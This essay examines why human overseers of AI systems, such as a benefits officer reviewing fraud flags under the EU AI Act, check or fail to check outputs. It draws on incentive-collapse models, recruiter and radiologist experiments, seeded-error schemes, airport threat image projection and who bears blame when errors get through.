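# Why human overseers of AI check or fail to check, and who is blamed when the system fails

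## Who oversees an AI system and what the overseer must want

Human oversight of an AI system means watching what the system does and stepping in when its output is wrong. Lawmakers rely on it where a wrong output can seriously harm someone, for instance by depriving them of a job, a loan or a welfare payment. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, requires that people be able to supervise the systems it classes as high-risk while they run. The Act includes a good deal about what these people must be able to do, but very little about why they would make the effort or what happens to them when they miss an error.

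### A benefits officer and a fraud flag

Suppose a public agency pays sickness benefit and has bought an AI system to look for fraud. The system compares each application with other records and flags the suspicious ones. An officer opens each flagged application and decides whether to pay the claim or stop it. Some flags are false, for example when an applicant has moved house and two databases hold different addresses. If the officer notices the error, the applicant is paid. Otherwise someone who is ill goes without income and has to prove they did nothing wrong.

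Under the definitions on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the company that developed the system and sells it under its own name is the provider, and the agency, which uses the system under its own authority, is the deployer. The officer is the overseer and the applicant is the affected person. Article 3 defines neither role, and neither falls under "operator", the Act's collective term for providers, deployers, manufacturers, importers and the like. Langer, Dachselt and colleagues explain in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar, that overseers can be employees who use the system in their own work or third parties. The benefits officer is an employee who both decides claims with the system's help and supervises the system.

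The European Commission's *Essential Services* page, which gives examples for classifying AI systems, includes a case almost identical to this one. A system flags benefit applications for signs of fraud, and a human case handler then assesses the flagged claims. The Commission counts the system as high-risk because a flag can already expose the applicant to extra scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal. High-risk systems must have human involvement, so adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of that class, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes in its commentary on the Commission's draft guidelines.

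### What Article 14 requires, and from when

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the consolidated text of the EU AI Act's requirement for human oversight. Oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, especially risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The provider must build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer to put in place, and these must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider must also supply the system in a form that lets overseers understand its capacities and limits, monitor it for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse an output, halt the system safely and "remain aware" of automation bias.

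Article 14 requires that overseers be able to do these things, but for most systems it obliges nobody to examine any particular output. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. But EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

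Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. Psychologists documented it in aviation long before current AI. An officer with this bias may act on a system's flag without reading the file, even if they have never concluded that the system is reliable. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that this is the only psychological bias the Act names and, to their knowledge, the first cognitive bias explicitly mentioned in any EU provision. The legislative history does little to explain why the Act names this one.

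Laux and Ruschemeier's main complaint is that the provider has the duty to enable awareness of the bias, while the bias occurs at the deployer's premises and its causes include tiredness, workload and training, which a software company cannot control. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat notification as enough, and they argue that the duty should be read as requiring measures that make the bias less likely. In the benefits office, a paragraph in the manual can tell the officer that people over-rely on flags, but it doesn't reduce the number of files the officer has to get through by Friday.

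Article 14 does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council postponed it in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which was published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026. The requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems, those in the areas listed in Annex III of the Act, now apply from 2 December 2027. The original date was 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI embedded in products already covered by EU product-safety law, the requirements apply from 2 August 2028. The legislators' reasons included delays in technical standards and in national arrangements for assessing conformity.

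A system that flags benefit fraud falls under Annex III, so the rules start to apply to the officer's work in December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The AI Act therefore gives an agency that installed its system in 2025 and leaves the design unchanged until August 2030 to comply.

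### Four conditions for effective oversight

An officer whom the law enables to oversee a system may still do it badly. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. From that purpose they derive four conditions, all of which a person must meet to be an effective overseer.

An overseer has causal power if they can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues exclude pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work or a workplace that by default ignores what the overseer does. The benefits officer has causal power if clearing a flag releases the payment. If a flag stops the payment immediately and a clearance takes six weeks to go through, the officer has little power over the harm that the applicant cares about most.

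Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation. The officer does not need perfect knowledge, but does need to know what set off the flag, what kinds of mistake the system tends to make and what will follow from each decision. Anchoring can weaken this access, because a person who sees the system's output first tends to notice the evidence that fits it. Sterz and colleagues mention withholding the output until the person has formed a view, but this has limited use here, since the officer receives a file only because the system flagged it.

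Self-control means that the overseer can choose any available course of action and follow through on it. An overseer can lose self-control through severe lack of sleep, or because the monitoring job is so dull that a normal person cannot keep their mind from wandering.

The last condition, fitting intentions, concerns what the overseer wants. Sterz and colleagues define it as having intentions "that are fitting for their role (or some other relevant standard)". In oversight, this means the overseer intends *pro tanto* (a philosophers' term meaning roughly "as far as that consideration goes") to mitigate any risks, while giving suitable weight to other relevant factors, such as the interests of users and other stakeholders. A benefits officer with fitting intentions wants to catch false flags before they hurt someone, but also takes seriously the agency's interest in not paying fraudsters,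 and so does not approve every claim.

Power, knowledge and self-control are also, on this account, exactly what makes someone morally responsible for an outcome. Sterz and colleagues take that view of responsibility from earlier philosophical work, and it lets them compress the four conditions into a formula:

Effectiveness = moral responsibility + fitting intentions

The plus sign means "and". Effectiveness comes in degrees, and how much power or knowledge is enough depends on the setting. The formula follows from the definitions, not from experiments, and Sterz and colleagues present their account as one of several possible ones. Langer and colleagues' seminar report repeats the four conditions, but several people worked on both publications, so the repetition is weak evidence of wider agreement. The account is useful here mainly because it separates being able to check from wanting to.

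### Able to check, and not checking

An overseer who has power, knowledge and self-control can still fail, most commonly from lack of motivation. The officer has the time to go through the records, can see what triggered the flag and could clear it. But going through the records is tedious, upholding the flag takes one click, and any harm from a mistake falls on the applicant.

An overseer can also have conflicting interests. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a manager who has to invite the best candidates to interview and also guard against unfairness in the AI system that ranks them. If the manager can correct an unfair ranking only by inviting people who look weaker on paper, they cannot do both jobs well. The benefits officer is in much the same position if the agency judges its staff by the amount of fraud they stop.

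An overseer may also have ill intent. A racist who oversees a university admissions system could deliberately override outputs that rank people of colour highly. The power to override makes such an overseer more dangerous, and better training in how the system works would not help. Sterz and colleagues also mention a milder case, in which people in badly designed jobs override outputs to feel needed.

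Sterz and colleagues find almost no direct equivalent of fitting intentions in the AI Act, which regulates actions rather than motives. They add that the Act's penalties give a strong incentive to comply. This is true for the agency and the software company, but the penalties in Article 99 are for infringements by operators, and an employee who oversees a system is not an operator. The penalties affect the officer's incentives only through how the agency manages its own staff.

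### Moral responsibility, accountability and liability

If moral responsibility requires power, knowledge and self-control, as on this account, then a person who lacks any of them is not morally responsible for the outcome, even if their name is on the decision. If the officer's screen shows only the word "flagged" and the officer has no access to the records behind it, an officer who lets a false flag stand is not morally responsible for the applicant's loss. The manager who chose that screen may well be. Several people can be responsible for the same risk, so the officer having some real choice would not excuse the manager.

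Read literally, the definition would excuse an officer who never opens the file, because that officer does not know that the flag is false. That can't be right, since the officer's ignorance is of their own making. A sensible fix is to apply the definition to the moment when the officer decided not to open the file. If they knew then that files needed reading and could have read this one, they are responsible for not checking, and their later ignorance is no defence. If the caseload left only a minute per file, they may not be responsible.

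An employer or a court may hold the officer to account either way, because neither has to apply a philosopher's test. Sterz and colleagues use Mark Bovens's definition of accountability as "an obligation to explain and to justify" one's conduct. The officer owes that explanation to the agency, which can discipline the officer if it does not accept it. Legal liability is exposure to a legal sanction or a duty to compensate. Its tests differ between countries and areas of law, and Sterz and colleagues warn against using their account of responsibility as a blueprint for liability. Some legal rules make an organisation pay without proof that it was careless.

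After a single false flag, moral responsibility, accountability and liability can fall on different people. Managers who set an impossible caseload may bear most of the moral responsibility, while the officer has to explain the decision at a disciplinary hearing and the agency compensates the applicant. It is troubling when someone is accountable or liable without being morally responsible. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* of oversight structures that give people the responsibility to prevent harm without the agency to do so, and so create an illusion of human control. By "responsibility" they must mean an assigned duty, since on the account of Sterz and colleagues a person without agency has no moral responsibility. Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone who absorbs the blame in that position a moral crumple zone.

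We need to know whether overseers like the benefits officer have reason to check, and who is blamed when an error gets through. The two affect each other. Expected blame is one reason to check, and Sterz and colleagues suggest that people who feel accountable may pay closer attention. They also suggest that an overseer who must file a report after every override may leave a wrong output alone because they lack a good explanation for changing it. Fear of blame gives the officer no reason to read the file if they will be blamed whether or not they read it, and it gives them a reason to agree with the machine if only overrides attract blame.

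Whether overseers check also affects who is blamed. An officer who has stopped reading files leaves a long record of upheld flags under their name. When the false ones come to light, the agency and the software company can easily use that record to treat the failure as one employee's negligence, even if the agency had assigned more files than anyone could have read.

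## Why the reason to check fades as the AI improves

An officer who is rewarded for correct decisions gains from reading a file only if the flag on it turns out to be false. As false flags become rarer, reading the file changes the decision less often but stays just as tedious. In *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon described how an organisation must pay more to keep people checking an AI as it becomes more reliable. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), Yin, Su and Li extended the result to a much wider range of pay schemes and called the problem incentive collapse.

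### What checking is worth to the overseer

In the model of Yin and colleagues, the AI gives a wrong output with probability p. The overseer chooses an effort e between 0, which means accepting whatever the AI produces, and 1, which means checking as thoroughly as possible. Effort has a cost c(e), which can stand for time, tedium or anything else that makes checking unpleasant. If the AI is wrong, the overseer notices and corrects the error with probability q(e). The final output is wrong only if the AI errs and the overseer misses it, so:

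accuracy = 1 − p(1 − q(e))

Each extra unit of effort the overseer puts into checking is at least as burdensome as the last and catches no more errors. Full effort catches every error. The employer can see whether outputs are correct, but not how much effort the overseer makes. The overseer knows the AI's error rate and chooses the level of effort that best balances expected pay against the burden of checking.

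Suppose the agency pays a reward R for every correct decision. More effort raises the chance of a reward only in cases where the AI has erred, so the overseer adds effort up to the point where

p × R × q′(e) = c′(e)

The left side is the extra expected pay from slightly more effort, and the right side is the extra cost of that effort. With q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, the equation becomes e = pR.

An officer who catches half of the AI's errors has e = 0.5 and bears an effort cost of 0.125 per file. To get that effort, the agency must set R at 5 when the AI errs once in 10 files, 50 when it errs once in 100, and 500 when it errs once in 1,000. Nearly all of this money pays for work the AI did. At the lowest error rate, an officer who never opens a file can expect to be paid 499.50 per decision, and checking at e = 0.5 raises that by only 0.25, to 499.75.

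An agency is more likely to keep the reward where it is. The table shows what happens in the same example if R stays at 5.

| AI errors per 1,000 files | Share the overseer catches | Errors left per 1,000 files | Reward needed to catch half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100% | 0 | 2.50 |
| 100 | 50% | 50 | 5 |
| 50 | 25% | 37.5 | 10 |
| 10 | 5% | 9.5 | 50 |
| 1 | 0.5% | 0.995 | 500 |

When the AI improves from 200 errors to 100, the final result gets worse, because the officer used to catch every error and now catches half. Further improvement makes the final result better again, but only because the AI makes fewer mistakes. Applicants are safer in the last row than in the second, but human oversight contributes almost nothing to this, since the officer corrects about five errors in a million files.

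For the benefits officer, p is the share of flags that are false, which can be high even if the system is very accurate overall. Suppose 100 of 10,000 applications are fraudulent, and the system flags 90 of those and 45 honest ones. It misclassifies only 55 applications, about half a percent, but a third of its flags are false. An officer who knows this has good reason to read the files. Incentive collapse is a bigger threat where someone has to review every output and the few wrong ones are among thousands of right ones.

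### Two impossibility results

Yin and colleagues prove that the problem extends beyond the particular functions in the example. Their first theorem covers pay that depends linearly on the number of correct outputs, for a risk-neutral overseer, meaning one who values a gamble at its average payout. To sustain a given minimum level of effort, expected pay must be at least C/p, where C is a constant that depends on that level. Bastani and Cachon's result is a special case. Random spot checks do not avoid the problem, because an agency that verifies one decision in ten and pays only for those must make each reward ten times as large to get the same effort.

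The second theorem shows that expected pay must still grow without limit as p approaches zero under more elaborate schemes, such as a bonus for a perfect month or pay that depends on agreement with colleagues. It covers every scheme that bases pay only on which outputs were correct and never lowers pay for a better record. When the AI hardly ever errs, a careless overseer's record looks almost the same as a careful one's, so the record contains little information that any formula could use to tell them apart.

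The general theorem, however, gives a much lower floor. For a risk-neutral overseer, this floor rises with the logarithm of 1/p, so a fall in the error rate from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000 triples it, while the floor for linear pay rises a hundredfold. The theorem doesn't establish how close a pay scheme could come to the lower floor. Real error rates also never reach zero, so an employer needs to know whether it can afford effective pay at its AI's actual error rate.

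Both results assume that the employer can withhold pay but cannot fine the overseer. A large enough fine for each missed error would create the same incentive without the enormous wage bill, though fear of penalties changes an overseer's decisions in other ways. Yin and colleagues propose placing known errors among the real cases and rewarding the overseer for finding them, so that the reason to check does not depend on the AI's own error rate.

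Without such a remedy, an organisation may reasonably decide not to pay for checking. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary of Bastani and Cachon's research lists three things rational managers might do instead: limit or delay their use of advanced AI, rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged. An agency whose system counts as high-risk under the EU AI Act cannot openly choose to rely on the AI alone, but it can do much the same by appointing an overseer and giving that person no reason to check.

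Bastani and Cachon's research also suggests that AI with predictable weak spots is cheaper to oversee. In the example, suppose the AI errs once in 100 files, but all the errors fall in a recognisable tenth of them, such as the files of applicants who have recently moved. Within that tenth the error rate is 1 in 10, so a reward of 5 is enough. The agency then pays an average of about 0.48 per file across all files, instead of nearly 50, and the officer still catches half of the errors.

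### Recruiters with better and worse AI

Economists had already suggested that a team could perform worse with a better AI. Stanford HAI's *When the Best AI Isn't Necessarily the Best AI* introduces work by the economist Susan Athey and colleagues on the trade-offs that arise when giving an AI system more authority reduces the motivation of the people around it. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) modeled the problem and then ran an experiment with professional recruiters.

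In the model, a recruiter sees an AI's score for a candidate and either acts on it or investigates, at a cost C, to learn for certain whether the candidate is good enough to hire. C is measured as a fraction of what a correct decision is worth to the recruiter, and it is below one half. Investigating makes sense only if acting on the score has more than a C chance of being wrong. A more precise AI gives more reliable scores, but more of them are convincing enough that the recruiter doesn't investigate. The recruiter is always right at both extremes, investigating everyone if the AI is useless and nobody if it is perfect. Between these extremes some errors get through, so joint accuracy first falls and then rises as the AI improves.

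Dell'Acqua's curve is U-shaped only if effort always reveals the truth. If recruiters who investigate can still be wrong, the curve starts lower and looks more like a J, as Dell'Acqua acknowledges. The dip is also limited, because recruiters skip the investigation only when the chance of error is below C, which keeps the team's overall error rate below C too. Accuracy can fall a long way only if checking takes a lot of effort relative to what the recruiter gains from being right. Many overseers are in that position, because the harm from a mistake falls on someone else.

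For the experiment, Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters through an online freelance platform and gave each of them 44 applications for a software job. They had to decide whom to interview, judging only mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey of adult skills that included test scores, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. He paid recruiters their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. He randomly assigned each recruiter a perfect AI, a "Good AI" that was right about 85% of the time, a "Bad AI" that was right about 75% of the time, or no AI, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were for practice, with feedback. The main analysis covers the other 32 and excludes 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

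The figures below add Dell’Acqua's estimated effects to the average for recruiters without AI.

| | No AI | Bad AI | Good AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Accuracy weighted by confidence (1–10) | 7.08 | 7.37 | 7.16 | 7.84 |
| Seconds per application | 20.2 | 30.2 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| Clicks per application | 8.1 | 8.7 | 8.2 | 8.1 |

Recruiters with the worse AI decided correctly slightly more often than those with the better AI, but the gap of one percentage point could easily be chance (p = 0.52). When the score also counts recruiters' confidence, the gap is borderline significant (p = 0.06, or 0.05 with further controls). The difference in time is much clearer. Recruiters with the worse AI spent about 11 seconds longer on each application, but they did not click on significantly more information.

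The paper's title doesn't quite fit these numbers. Recruiters with the Good AI spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI, so there is little sign that the better system put them to sleep. The worse system seems instead to have made recruiters work harder than usual.

The behavioural economist Jason Collins (2024) points out in *Human-AI collaboration* that the Good AI alone would have been right 85% of the time, while recruiters using it managed about 74%, so on this task they would have done better by following it blindly. Collins also notes that the descriptions of the two systems differed in wording ("very well" against "well", for example) as well as in the accuracy figure, so nobody can tell which difference the recruiters were reacting to. Collins expects the difference in time to replicate but not the difference in accuracy. The HBS AI Institute's 2026 retrospective,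 *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, still cites the study as a working paper and stresses that Dell’Acqua does not recommend deploying worse AI.

Later work gives more support to the prediction that effort falls than to the prediction that accuracy falls. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025), people judged whether statements were true with the help of an AI's probability estimates. They put in less effort when the AI was confident, as Dell'Acqua's model predicts. But this did less harm than the better information did good, and people did best when they saw the AI's full estimate. Their main mistake was to trust their own judgement too much. When the AI was confident, they were less accurate than the AI alone.

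Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes Moehring's study of hundreds of radiologists. The AI outperformed about three-quarters of them, but those with access to it did no better on average than those without. They gave its predictions too little weight and overlooked that they and the AI were often looking at the same evidence.

An overseer can check too little and override too much at the same time, for example by skimming a file and then trusting a hunch over the AI. An increase in overrides therefore does not show that overseers are checking more.

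### Choosing whether to verify at all

In the example with e = pR, effort declines smoothly but never reaches zero, because the first bit of effort is hardly a burden. Real checking often has a threshold. The officer has to open the file, find the other database and work out which address is current before they have any chance of spotting the mistake.

Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model this kind of choice. A worker decides whether to do a task by hand or delegate it to the AI and, after delegating, how much effort to put into verification. Success brings the worker a benefit and failure a loss. A worker who detects an AI error must redo the task, which takes time and may itself go wrong. Verification is worth starting only if

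(AI error rate) × (value of a corrected error − cost of redoing the task) × (errors detected per unit of initial effort) > cost of that effort

where the value of a corrected error takes into account that the worker may fail at the task too. If the left side is smaller, a worker who delegates does best to verify nothing, though one who is efficient enough at the task does better still by working by hand. Workers therefore fall into three groups, who work by hand, delegate and verify, or delegate without verifying, and a small change in the AI or in the worker's skill can move someone abruptly from one group to another. In the benefits office, the officer may check reasonably well until an upgrade and then stop altogether.

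Under this condition, it is rational for workers who are slow at spotting mistakes to stop checking first. Suppose the AI's success rate rises from 65%, the default in Huang and colleagues' illustration, to 95%. The error rate falls to a seventh of what it was, so a worker must be seven times as good at detecting errors for checking to be worthwhile. Workers who are quick at spotting mistakes keep checking and benefit from the AI. Huang and colleagues show that a more capable AI can therefore reduce the value of some workers to their institution, even though nobody in the model is biased or misjudges the AI.

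Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, reach a more favourable result with a different model. Their worker has limited capacity and can use it to do each project more carefully or to complete more projects. If the worker judges the AI's ability correctly, total output always rises as the AI improves, because the effort saved on each project goes into others. Output can fall only if the worker overrates the AI and withdraws too much effort. The difference from Huang and colleagues comes largely from what each model measures. Qi and Wang add up successful projects, so one failure matters no more than one missed success. That isn't a good measure for a benefits agency, because processing an extra claim quickly does not make up for wrongly cutting off someone who is ill.

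### Missing what rarely appears

All of these models assume that people calculate, and most also assume that people know the AI's error rate. Real overseers learn about the AI from experience, and that experience is misleading. When people skip a precaution and nothing goes wrong, the saved effort encourages them to skip it again, which psychologists call learned carelessness. If one flag in 1,000 is false, an officer who approves 100 flags unread has a 90% chance of making no mistakes. An officer who does make a mistake may never hear of it unless the applicant appeals. De Véricourt and Gurkan, whose model Qi and Wang summarise, show that people who supervise a machine may never find out whether it is better than they are, partly because they explore too little.

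Rare errors are also harder to spot, even for someone who is trying. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search cluttered images for a tool. People missed about 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but about 30% when only 1% did. People who seldom find anything become quicker to conclude that nothing is there. Reading a benefit file differs from scanning an image, so these percentages do not carry over directly, but an officer who has seen 500 correct flags in a row may well read the next file expecting to find nothing wrong.

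In the terms of Yin and colleagues' model, this means q depends on the error rate as well as on effort. If scarcity halves the officer's chance of noticing an error at a given effort, the agency must double the reward, on top of the increase the 1/p rule already requires. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), an analysis of how to govern AI output where mistakes have severe consequences, concludes that verifying output can become more expensive when the output is highly accurate. It also points out that motivation does not remove the limit on how much one person can review. Better pay would therefore not be enough for an officer with too many files.

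### Motives other than pay

The overseer in these models cares only about their own rewards, losses and effort, and so lacks the fitting intentions that Sterz and colleagues require. Many benefits officers do care whether a sick person gets paid, and the theorems do not cover those officers.

Caring about the applicant enters the calculation in the same way as pay. If the officer feels a loss of m whenever a false flag gets through, effort in the example becomes e = p(R + m), so this motive also weakens for each file as errors become rare. But it costs the agency nothing and may be very strong. To catch half of the errors without any reward when one flag in 100 is false, an officer must value preventing one error 400 times as much as avoiding the effort of checking one file. If a check takes five minutes, that is about 33 hours of tedious work to save someone from losing their income, which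 a conscientious person might think well worth it. At one false flag in 1,000, the figure is 333 hours, or about eight weeks of full-time work, which few people would do for a stranger, however decent they are.

Professional pride can give an officer a reason to check that does not shrink with the error rate, because an officer who would be ashamed to sign an unread file feels that way whether or not the flag is false. This is the best reason to doubt that incentive collapse is inevitable. In its summary of Bastani and Cachon's work, the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative warns that professional norms alone cannot sustain attention when the AI rarely fails. That advice to managers is based on an economic model, not a measurement of how long pride lasts. Learned carelessness gives some reason to expect pride to wear down, especially if colleagues who don't read the files finish early and never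 get into trouble.

Concern for reputation has been tested more directly, with discouraging results. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) hired 450 freelancers to categorise images with the help of AI recommendations. An evaluator's ratings decided who would be invited back at double pay. Some workers knew the evaluator would see only their accuracy, while others knew the evaluator would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer. The second group spent about two seconds longer on their initial answers, but those answers were no more accurate. They also switched to the AI's answer less often than the first group (26.2% of the time compared with 30.5%), and their final accuracy was lower (76.4% compared with 79.1%).

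Almog's companion experiment, *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), found a similar drop of 2.7 percentage points when being observed did not affect pay. Participants rejected advice they knew was 85% accurate, and the answers they gave instead were right only about a quarter of the time. In both experiments people wanted to look as if they trusted their own judgement. An agency that monitors how often its officers disagree with the AI may likewise get more disagreement without getting more errors corrected. Neither experiment involved a very accurate AI with rare and serious errors, so concern for reputation might do more good where a single missed error would become public.

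### When less checking is right

An overseer who checks less as the AI improves may be doing nothing wrong. Checking takes time that could go to other applicants, and at some point the errors it catches are not worth that time. In the example, if a missed error does harm H to the applicant, the level of effort that best balances harm against time spent checking is e = pH. With H at 100 and one error in 1,000 files, that level is only 0.1, so the overseer should let nine errors in ten go through.

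Agarwal and colleagues found that the best arrangement for their fact-checking task was to let the AI decide the cases it was confident about and send the rest to people. Their experiment used GPT-4o. They estimated that with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, the best arrangement would still send some cases to people but would be only negligibly better than full automation. Paying someone to check every output in work like this would therefore be a waste.

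The same conclusion may not hold for sickness benefit. Fact-checking accuracy counts all mistakes equally, but wrongly stopping a payment may do far more harm than wrongly making one. An AI can also be accurate on average but confidently wrong about one group, such as people who move house often. If the agency automated the cases the AI was confident about, no human would check the decisions about that group. Before reducing oversight, the agency needs to know how errors and harm are distributed, which it can learn only if someone examines at least a sample of the cases the AI is confident about.

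The problem is hardest when errors are rare but each does great harm. If H is 1,000 and one file in 1,000 contains an error, the best effort in the example is 1, a full check of every file. This costs 0.5 per file and prevents an average harm of 1, so it is worth doing. But to motivate that effort by rewarding correct decisions, the agency would have to pay 1,000 per file. A rational agency with no other way to motivate its officers would refuse, and one applicant in 1,000 would wrongly lose their benefit.

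## Paying for and auditing careful checking

An agency that pays overseers for correct decisions spends most of that money on work the AI did. Yin and colleagues avoid this with seeded errors, which they call sentinel tasks. In a randomly chosen share ρ of cases, the agency knowingly shows the overseer a false output and pays a bonus b for correcting it. The overseer knows ρ and b but can't tell which cases are seeded.

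### The seeded-error scheme

Slightly more effort raises the chance of catching a seed by q′(e), and any given case is a seed with probability ρ. A risk-neutral overseer therefore adds effort until

ρ × b × q′(e) = c′(e)

The equation no longer contains the AI's error rate p. With q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2, as before, it becomes e = ρb. If one file in 20 is a seed (ρ = 0.05) and the bonus is 10, the officer chooses e = 0.5 and catches half of the errors, real and planted. The agency pays only for the seeds the officer catches, or 0.05 × 10 × 0.5 = 0.25 per file, whether the AI errs once in 10 files or once in 10,000. When the agency rewarded correct decisions instead, it needed a reward of 500 to get the same effort at one error in 1,000 files.

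The scheme also helps when errors are rare but very harmful. When one file in 1,000 contains an error that does harm of 1,000, getting a full check by paying for accuracy costs 1,000 per file. With seeds, a bonus of 20 is enough and costs 1 per file. That equals the average harm prevented, so an agency that counts bonuses as a cost would do better with a bonus of 10, which costs 0.25 per file and prevents harm of 0.5.

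The impossibility theorems cover pay based only on which outputs were correct. They do not apply here because the agency also uses its knowledge of where it put the errors, which an ordinary spot check does not provide.

The model leaves out cheating by rejecting correct outputs, because its overseer either finds a real error or accepts the output. A benefits officer can only uphold or clear a fraud flag, so one who cleared every flag unread would collect every bonus. To prevent this, the agency would also have to plant flags it knows to be correct, taken from proven fraud cases, and deduct money from officers who clear them. Or it could pay the bonus only to officers who name the mistake.

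Yin and colleagues tested the scheme on simulated annotators who corrected an AI's labels in an American post-election survey and a protein dataset. The researchers measured the budget needed to estimate a quantity with a given precision. Seeding, combined with a method for choosing which cases to label, cut that budget by about 80% for the survey and 70% for the proteins. It still had an advantage on the survey data when the annotators valued the bonus at only a quarter to three-quarters of what the designers had assumed. But the annotators still chose their effort by the model's formula, so the savings depend on real people responding to incentives in roughly that way.

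### Fictional threats in airport luggage

Airports have long used a similar method on real security officers. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife into the image of a passenger's bag, typically in 1% to 4% of bags. An officer who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the software inserted it. If it did, the officer examines the bag again without the inserted image. EU rules require extra training for officers who catch too few of these images, and some airports reward or penalise officers according to their scores.

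*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million of these projections, shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years, and compared the officers' scores with their results in 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Officers found 79% of the items. The odds of finding an item were about 48% higher for each standard deviation increase in an officer's projection score. Scores on planted threats therefore partly reflect how well officers find real ones.

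It is less clear whether these tests make people better at checking. The average score at the airport rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues could not separate the possible causes, including experience, training, staff selection and officers coming to recognise the stored images. The airport used projection throughout, so there was no comparison group. Projection could plausibly help, because people tend to miss rare targets and projection makes them less rare. But this airport projected threats onto only 2.9% of bags, so targets were still rare.

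The scores also take a long time to become fair measures of an individual. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 where a score has consequences for the person, and reaching that level took an average of 214 projections per officer. A benefits officer who handles 20 files a day, with one seed in every 20, would need about a working year to see 214 seeds. The number would differ in another job, but an agency should be slow to discipline anyone over a few missed seeds. Paying a bonus for each seed caught doesn't require the same precision.

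### Problems with planting errors

Seeds work only if overseers can't recognise them. If an officer thinks an ordinary-looking file has probability r of being a seed, effort on that file is rb instead of ρb. If an officer can spot every seed before reading, r = 0 for all the real files, so the officer has no reason to check them.

Airports test security officers with software that adds fake threats to X-ray images of baggage, but the results often look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 officers rated 600 of these images and judged about a third unrealistic, for example because a gun lay on top of a small purse where no terrorist would leave it. The share was 65% when the software put the threat among loose items in a tray and 8% when it put it in a bag. Officers may learn to look for odd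 images instead of weapons, and their test scores probably overstate how many real threats they would catch.

Yin and colleagues suggest using real AI mistakes that someone later corrected. In the benefits office, these could be incorrect flags that applicants overturned on appeal. Such mistakes look realistic because they are real, but they over-represent the kinds that people notice and contest, so an officer trained on them might get no better at finding other kinds.

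Seeds also take up working time. If one real flag in 1,000 is wrong and one file in 20 is a seed, the officer will find more than 50 planted errors for every real one. The officer could then come to think the AI is much worse than it is, and wrongly override it more often. For data labelling, Yin and colleagues derive the seeding rate that best balances extra effort against cases lost to testing. With a bonus of 10, fixed pay of 1 per case and seeds that cost nothing to make, that rate is about 9%.

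A seed must never affect a real person. At the airport this is easy, because the bag is still on the belt and the officer can look again. If the agency altered a live application and the officer missed the error, the applicant's payment might stop. An officer who noticed something odd might still write to ask the applicant about an address they never gave. The agency would have to use closed cases under changed names, or block every letter and payment decision until the system had removed the seed.

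There must also be a known right answer. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies people who judge which of two AI responses is better, a task on which annotators can legitimately disagree. It proposes monitoring whether annotators are consistent with themselves. This works in the paper's model because careless annotators answer at random, but it would not catch an officer who upholds every flag, since always agreeing with the machine is perfectly consistent.

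Officers may resent being tested with fakes, but there is little direct evidence on how much. Some indirect evidence comes from *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), a laboratory experiment by the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld. Most participants did less for an employer who imposed a minimum level of performance than for one who left the choice to them. An agency could reduce resentment by announcing the scheme in advance and using it to award bonuses rather than to catch officers' mistakes.

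### Answering for the result or for the method

An agency that can't pay bonuses can still require its officers to explain their decisions. It can hold them accountable for whether a decision turned out to be right (outcome accountability) or for how they reached it, regardless of the result (process accountability).

The difference matters a great deal when errors are rare. An officer who answers only for outcomes can approve everything and almost never have to explain a mistake. Accuracy pay has the same weakness. If a supervisor instead picks files at random and asks which records the officer consulted, the officer has to account for an unread file even when the flag on it was correct. The officer's incentive to check then depends on how often the supervisor asks, much as it depends on ρ in the seeding scheme.

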